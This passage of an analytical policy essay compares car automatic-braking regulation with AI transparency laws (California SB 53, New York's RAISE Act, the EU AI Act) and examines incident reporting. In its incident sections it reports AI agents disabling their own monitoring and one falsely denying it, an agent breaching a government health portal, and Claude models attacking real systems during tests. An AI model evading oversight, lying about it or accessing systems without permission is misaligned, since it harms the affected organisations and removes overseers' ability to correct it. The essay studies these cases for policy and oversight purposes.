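NHTSA published that proposal on 24 November 2026. It would move the deadline for large makers from September 2029 to September 2031, and for small ones from 2030 to 2032. The agency proposed the delay mainly because its preliminary tests of 2025 models showed problems at high speed and in low light. It also asked for data on false alarms and the danger of unexpected braking, and gave the public 60 days to comment. The 2029 deadline stands until the agency adopts a final rule.

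Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) called the delay unnecessary. The group, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, argued that carmakers already had more than five years, and that 90 percent of new cars have some form of AEB. The second point is weak, because having AEB doesn't show that a car can pass a much harder test. The group also found it odd that the government was speeding up the introduction of driverless cars, which rely on automatic braking, while giving makers of ordinary cars more time.

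About 720 more people would die in two years without the standard, based on NHTSA's 2024 estimate. That figure probably overstates the effect of the delay, since the agency expected many cars to comply before the deadline. But the agency has not published the test results in enough detail for anyone to judge whether two more years are necessary.

The delay also affects any comparison with AI. The makers completed their voluntary pledge in 2026, but none of them yet has to certify that its AEB meets a federal standard. NHTSA's system of certificates and recalls is a good model for checking companies' claims, but it will not apply to AEB until at least 2029.

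### What AI developers must publish

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers frontier models, which the law defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the AI law archive AGORA, requires such a company to publish and follow a framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover matters such as danger thresholds, safeguards, the security of unreleased models and the company's own use of its models. If the company materially changes the framework, it must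 publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

The company must also publish a report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the model's intended uses, a summary of the risk assessments and their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

A developer must publish any restrictions that apply generally to a model's use, but neither document has to state which products have a filter or what share of requests passes through it. A company could therefore comply fully with SB 53 without telling API customers whether the chat app's safeguards also apply to the API.

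The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions of a frontier model and a large developer as California's law. It also requires the same two documents, though the framework must describe the company's practices "in detail". The Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services, funded by the developers, that can write further rules, so New York's requirements could become more specific than California's. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the date the Act takes effect.

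Both state laws face some political risk. A December 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a light national standard, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explained.

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, with extra duties for the most powerful models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) sets out one voluntary way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused. Meta must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

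Developers who sign the code's safety chapter send the Commission's AI Office a framework and a detailed report on each of their most powerful models. They promise to publish summaries only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risk, so the Office may know much more about a model's safeguards than the model's users do.

The table compares the three AI regimes with the car standard.

| Law | What the company must produce | Largest penalty | Required outside check | In force in December 2026? |
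|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 127 | A certificate for every car | Recall, plus fines | NHTSA can buy and test any model | No: 2029, or 2031 under the proposal |
| SB 53 | A public framework and model reports | $1 million per violation | None | Yes |
| RAISE Act | A public framework and model reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | None | No: January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and code | Reports to the regulator, with some public summaries | 3% of worldwide revenue, or €15 million if higher | Outside evaluators, with exceptions | Yes, with fines since August 2026 |

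### False, misleading and incomplete statements

Both state laws forbid developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead the public about whether they are following their frameworks. A true statement can be misleading if it leaves something out. If a company announced that a filter against weapons requests covered 98 percent of its traffic, but did not mention that the filter was off for the customers who asked the most dangerous questions, a court might find the statement misleading even though the number was correct.

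The ban has a large exception for statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's report on its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6 counted a missing answer as a no, which was inaccurate but apparently honest. A prosecutor would probably struggle to punish a mistake like that, and doing so would probably do little good.

The EU's rules go further in one respect, because the Commission can fine a developer that gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information. Incompleteness alone is enough for a fine, but this power covers only answers given to the Commission, not gaps in a public system card.

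The penalties also differ greatly in size. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Legislators cut it in the same round of amendments that added the good-faith exception. For a company trying to raise money or win government contracts, an official finding that it misled the public would probably do more harm than the fine.

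### Who would find out

A ban on false statements has little effect if nobody can discover that a statement is false. SB 53 does not create anything like NHTSA's test programme. Early proposals in California would have required third-party audits, but the final law does not, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* points out. A developer's framework must describe its approach to using outside assessors, but the developer seems free to use very few.

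The EU code comes closer to requiring an outside check. Developers who sign it agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to their own tests. They can skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they look for suitable evaluators and cannot find any. The second exception could be important because so few organisations do this work.

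California's SB 53 relies partly on employees, protecting certain staff who report serious dangers. These staff may know things that no outside tester could learn. The law also lets companies redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and keep the full text for five years. An investigator could therefore compare the two versions later, as METR did, by agreement, for one of Anthropic's reports.

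### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 had its first public test within six weeks of taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model to reach the High threshold for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a non-profit that watches AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required at that level. These safeguards were against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or hiding what it can do. Releasing the model without them would break OpenAI's own published rules, which SB 53 makes illegal.

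OpenAI denied this and told Fortune it was confident that it had complied with the law. Fortune reported at the time that the company considered the framework's wording ambiguous. OpenAI said it had meant to require these safeguards only for a model that combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. The Midas Project argued that the framework was clear, and that OpenAI could not show that the model lacked autonomy when an earlier, weaker model had led public tests of long tasks.

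The Midas Project raised this complaint by comparing two published documents, the framework and the model's system card, and did not need access to OpenAI's servers. But a court or regulator could not determine from those documents how autonomous the model was, and would need test results or expert evidence.

The good-faith exception would only partly protect OpenAI. It covers reasonable statements about complying with the framework, but does not mention SB 53's separate duty to comply with it. If the framework did require the safeguards, OpenAI could have broken the law even if it sincerely believed it had complied. A car maker is in the same position if a car it honestly certified fails a test.

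Only California's attorney general can seek a penalty under SB 53. The office told Fortune that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so its silence is poor evidence of whether OpenAI complied. No published ruling has settled what the framework means.

The dispute also exposes a weakness in the law. NHTSA writes the car standards, but under SB 53 each developer writes the framework it must follow. It is easier to catch a developer breaking a precise promise than a vague one, so if penalties for breaking frameworks became common, developers would have a reason to write less in them. The braking pledge had a similar ambiguity, over whether its target applied separately to heavier vehicles, but it at least gave a number for the target.

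### What developers disclosed in 2026

Crash records let researchers check AEB without relying on tests. The closest equivalent for AI is a record of incidents in which a model did something harmful or unauthorised, and developers published many more such records in 2026.

By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company thought the cause could be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

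In the most serious known delay, the Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

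Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. In each, a Claude model broke into a real system outside the company during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) faulted the models' behaviour as well as the configuration error. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and carried on recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment.

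UK government testers reported a Claude incident that is not among those four. Anthropic's count is therefore accurate for the cases it assessed but incomplete as a total for Claude. The extra case also shows why it is useful for someone other than the developer to be able to report incidents. This is routine for crashes, because the police write the reports and car makers have no say in them.

### What the law would have caught

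Few of these cases would clearly have triggered a report under SB 53. The law requires a developer to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But three of the four kinds of critical incident involve actual death, injury or catastrophic harm. According to the published accounts, neither the Medicare breach nor Anthropic's four break-ins caused such harm.

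The fourth kind of incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. OpenAI's two monitoring cases from October come closest to meeting this description, particularly the one with the false denial. The behaviour must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether it did in these cases.

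The public cannot find out whether OpenAI reported them, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymous, combined information about incidents each year, starting in January 2027. New York's law will require reports within 72 hours and keep them confidential in the same way. Its annual summaries are due from January 2028.

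The deadlines also start only when the developer discovers an incident or has good reason to believe one has happened. A developer with poor monitoring may discover an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline. The reports go to a state office, so neither law would have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Companies have so far voluntarily told the public far more than either state's law requires, but they can stop at any time.

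### The missing denominator

Nineteen cases could be a lot or very few. To calculate a rate, a reader would need to know how many tasks OpenAI's agents carried out in the same period, how much of that work the company monitored, and how it decided which cases to publish.

The table shows how misleading a bare count can be, using two invented developers.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
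| Agent tasks in a year | 1 billion | 10 million |
| Serious incidents that happened | 200 | 20 |
| Incidents the developer noticed | 100 | 4 |
| Incidents it published | 20 | 4 |
| True incidents per million tasks | 0.2 | 2 |

Developer A published five times as many incidents as B, but its agents were ten times safer. A looks worse because people use its agents more and because it notices half of what goes wrong, while B notices a fifth. If B improved its monitoring, its published count would rise even if its agents stayed the same. A company that fears this comparison has a reason to monitor less carefully or publish fewer incidents.

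Car safety researchers start with much better numbers. According to NHTSA, police recorded nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes involving light vehicles in the United States in 2019, with 1,798 deaths and 574,000 injuries. Governments also know how many vehicles are registered and roughly how far people drive them. The PARTS researchers didn't have the mileage of particular cars, but they could use how often other drivers hit those cars from behind as a substitute. AI has no obvious equivalent, because nobody keeps an independent count of a mishap that happens to agents equally often with or without a given safeguard.

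A total for all tasks might not be the right denominator. Anthropic's four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests with a faulty connection to the internet. The best measure of the models' recklessness would be the share of such tests in which they attacked a real system, and counting ordinary conversations with Claude would only lower that share. For the Medicare breach, the right denominator might be the number of tasks in which an agent came across a website it had no permission to enter.

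Developers could supply much of the missing information. They have usage records on their own servers and could publish the number of agent tasks, the share that a monitor reviewed and their rule for disclosing incidents. If they kept the same definitions for a few years, the figures would show whether incidents per task were falling, even if nobody could compare companies.

### Harm too rare to count

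Better records would still not be enough to measure the harm the new laws mainly address. AEB prevents a kind of crash that happens millions of times a year, so its effect on crashes is clear in the data, but even PARTS included too few deaths to measure its effect on deaths reliably. Catastrophes that kill more than 50 people at once should be far rarer than fatal crashes.

Suppose one expert thinks that AI has a 1 in 10 chance of causing such a catastrophe each year, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 100. A year without one is 90 percent likely on the first view and 99 percent likely on the second, so it would give neither expert much reason to change their mind. If the yearly risk stayed the same, it would take about 300 years without a catastrophe to be 95 percent confident that the risk was below 1 in 100.

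The risk will not stay the same for even one year, let alone 300. Cars from 2015 are still on the road and crash in much the same way, so researchers can keep collecting data about them. But a leading AI model may have a successor within weeks, and by the time its developer has a long safety record for it, most customers are using another model with different abilities.

Smaller incidents are the best available substitute for data on catastrophes, but nobody knows how to convert them into a probability of catastrophe. If one break-in in a thousand led to a disaster, four of them would be a serious warning, but if only one in ten million did, they would matter mainly to the companies whose systems the models entered. Car researchers can estimate the equivalent ratio because they have hundreds of injuries for every death in a rear-end crash. There are too few examples of AI catastrophes to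 calculate one.

Incident reports are more useful for finding out how safeguards fail. A single case can disprove a claim that something cannot happen, even without a denominator. Anthropic's four cases show that telling a model it is in a simulation does not make the simulation secure, and other developers can check their own test systems for the same fault. The Medicare case shows that a victim can be unaware of an agent's unauthorised access for months. If investigators know which control failed, when somebody noticed and what the developer changed, they can test whether the repair works without waiting for enough accidents to calculate a rate.
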